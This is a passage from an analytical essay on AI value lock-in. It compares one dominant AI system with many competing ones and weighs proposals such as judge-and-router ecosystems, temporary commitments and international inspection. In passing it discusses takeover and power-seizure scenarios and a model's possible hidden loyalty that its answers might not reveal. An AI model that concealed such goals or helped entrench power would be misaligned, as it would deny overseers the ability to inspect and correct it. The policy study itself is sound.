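| Self-modification | People who make their own beliefs unshakeable | None, though the wider effect depends on who does it |
| An end to outside competition | No rival that could force a change | A singleton or something close to it |
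| Very strong defences | No power that can conquer another | Several powers, each secure in its own territory |

A large market share provides almost none of this. A company with 90 percent of the world's customers has no police and can't stop a government from training another model. It would, however, have influence over successor systems, because a company that trained most of the world's AI systems would choose most of their preferences. Even then, a rival could train systems with different preferences.

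Most of these mechanisms could also work without a singleton. If the world stayed divided into two blocs, each bloc's government might make its own values permanent at home, and strong defences would protect both from interference. Lock-in inside a country therefore does not require the third condition in the chain, that one system wins across borders.

A government could gain permanent control by starting with temporary control and repeatedly extending it. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and imagines leaders who can probably hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the leaders have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and would almost certainly lose power eventually.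 If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves with each stage, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

A dominant system's values could be liberal ones. MacAskill notes that the American founders' ideas have lasted over 250 years in modified form, and that AI-enforced institutions based on them could last much longer. He thinks it reasonably likely that events in the lifetimes of people now alive will have such long-lasting effects. That estimate assumes that AGI arrives and sets off explosive technological progress, so it depends on whether AI can speed up its own development, which is uncertain.

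### Why a dominant system's values might not last

Robin Hanson, who doubted in 2008 that one AI team could leave the rest behind, reviewed MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He objects that although cities, clubs and companies can outlive their members, their values often change. Software can last forever too, but its values change and it decays as programmers modify it. Immortality is also not enough for one power to take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with each other. Hanson thinks only a sudden leap to superintelligence by one system could produce the takeover MacAskill fears, and he is sceptical of such a leap.

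Reloading an original AGI partly answers the point about decay, because software, unlike a city, can be copied exactly. But an exact copy may still apply an old rule badly in a situation that the people who wrote the rule never imagined. The plan also requires its rulers to know what goal they have given the AGI. Current developers often don't know what goals their systems have, and a preference they thought they had removed can return when someone compresses the model. An AI-enforced treaty would be harder still, because each country would have to read the goals of the other's systems from their weights.

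Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this century could fix the course of the very long-term future, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”* on Cold Takes.

Today's market gives more immediate reasons to doubt that a dominant system's values would last. Users switch, as xAI found when it fell from first place on OpenRouter to outside the top five within months. Developers also replace their models often. If a company released a new model every six months and each one kept 95 percent of its predecessor's leanings, about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) of the original leanings would remain after ten years and 20 releases.

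But a new model can keep the old one's values. A company can train every release on the same written principles and compare each with the last, which is a modest version of the check that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. Frequent replacement gives only the company regular chances to change a model's values. Switching between systems is a stronger safeguard because the user makes the choice, but it works only if the alternatives differ on the subject that matters. For example, a Chinese user who moves from one registered chatbot to another may find that both avoid the same subjects.

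States can build their own controls too, and China already has. Such controls make it harder for a foreign system to entrench its values worldwide, but easier for a government to entrench its own at home.

### The bomb and the internet

Drexel uses two historical cases to argue against relying on a technological lead to spread values. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb ended after only four years, although many of the bomb's developers had expected the breakthrough to bring a lasting strategic advantage. He thinks later nuclear diplomacy did more than superior weapons to defeat the Soviet Union, but this is hard to test because so many other things contributed to the Soviet collapse.

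The bomb case shows that a determined rival can catch up quickly in a technology of the highest strategic importance. It is weaker evidence about AI because AI systems, unlike bombs, can help design their successors. AI systems also answer some questions and refuse others, which bombs don't do, so the case offers little evidence about how values spread.

The agreements that followed may be more relevant. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. That list has lasted half a century longer than the American monopoly did. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons anyway, so the treaty has not limited the bomb to those five. But it suggests that an arrangement between rivals can outlast one country's lead, much as MacAskill expects of AI-enforced treaties.

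Drexel's other case is the internet. China built filters and surveillance on top of it despite its open design. He concludes that designers' values do not last in a technology unless someone works to protect them.

This is good evidence that a powerful state can resist the values of an imported technology. It is less reassuring for a small country, which may not have its own search engines and social networks to replace the foreign ones. Changing a model is also harder than the comparison suggests. A censor can block a foreign newspaper and leave the rest of the network alone, but a model's leanings are spread through weights that retraining changes unreliably. China's controls have survived the move from desktop computers to phones and now to chatbots, so the state's values have outlasted those of the technology's designers there.

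British law, language and institutions spread across the world after Britain's industrial revolution, and supporters of the winner-takes-all view often cite this example. But British law took root mainly in places that Britain governed or settled. Steam engines helped Britain rule those places, while countries that only bought the engines did not usually adopt British courts.

### One system or many

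A single system could reduce the pressure to release models too early. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition gives developers a reason to test too little for risks and to under-report those they find. If each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. With only one such developer, the chance would be 10 percent, and perhaps lower, since it would have no rival to beat. But a developer whose customers can't leave may grow careless.

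Whether many systems are more dangerous than one depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each developer's model independently has a 10 percent chance of being faulty, a fault hurts only that model's users, and five developers have a fifth of the users each. The expected harm is 5 × 10 percent × 1/5, or 10 percent of users, the same as with one developer. If a single release can hurt everyone, for example by helping a terrorist make a virus, five developers are about four times as dangerous as one. Fewer systems are therefore safer against this kind of misuse, especially since a criminal can choose whichever has the weakest safeguards.

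The risk that an AI system's values are mistaken is a reason to prefer many systems to one. With only one, people might never see an answer that made them notice the mistake, and if they did notice, they would have no other system to switch to. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a world dictator could avoid entirely. He also thinks the people most likely to seize such power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

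Keeping many systems may require a strong authority. In his book, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because societies may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself cause the lock-in MacAskill wants to prevent. He accepts that free competition may also make values converge in the long run, as some prove fitter than others, but he guesses that a central regulator would make them converge much faster.

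### Designs that try to keep the benefits of both

One proposal is to build a single model that represents several value systems. If a user asked whether a government may ban a peaceful protest, the model could set out the main positions, answer according to the user's own values, or give each answer in proportion to the share of the population that holds it. People with different opinions would then share one well-tested system.

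Present training methods are poorly suited to this. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each of a set of model answers, and found that AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about. They think developers tend to assume a single, shared idea of quality. Someone must also decide which value systems count, and that decision is political. A government that denies a massacre could demand that models present the denial as one respectable view among several. A model that adopts each user's values avoids that dispute, but it may never show anyone a good argument against their opinion.

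Quirke and colleagues propose dividing the work among many models. Independent "judge" models would score thousands of specialised ones on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias, and a "router" would send each request to the most suitable model. A small developer could then win work by being the best at, say, tax law, without building a general assistant. Users could choose which qualities mattered most.

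However, the router might become the new centre of power. Whoever runs it decides which models are eligible and which judges to trust, and most users would accept its choices as they now accept a search engine's ranking. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that develops such routers. A system that puts users' preferences first might also send a dangerous request to the least cautious model, unless somebody restricts which models are eligible.

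The judges also have to make different mistakes. Quirke and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 percent

of cases. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. The similarity that Jiang and colleagues found between models from different companies is therefore a warning that ten judges may provide much less protection than their number suggests.

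With shared outside inspection, the models and their owners would stay separate but undergo the same tests. Inspectors from several countries could ask every leading model the same political questions in several languages and check whether it would help a small group seize power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, is a precedent. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

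Inspection would take up developers' time and require them to reveal some secrets. If a company replaces its model every six months and an inspection takes three, half the model's useful life is over before the results appear. Inspectors might need access to the weights to find a hidden loyalty, because the model's answers might not show it, but they could then leak the weights. A published report may embarrass a company, but stopping a release requires legal power, and Hanson's objection would apply again to an international body with that power.

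MacAskill's *Better Futures* essay series for Forethought lists "Explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. For example, a government might let one national laboratory run the most dangerous research for five years, with its authority lapsing unless the legislature voted to renew it. The country would get a pause in domestic racing without agreeing to a permanent monopoly. But five years is long enough for the process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity to begin, so the expiry date would protect the country only if the legislature could still refuse to renew the laboratory's authority.
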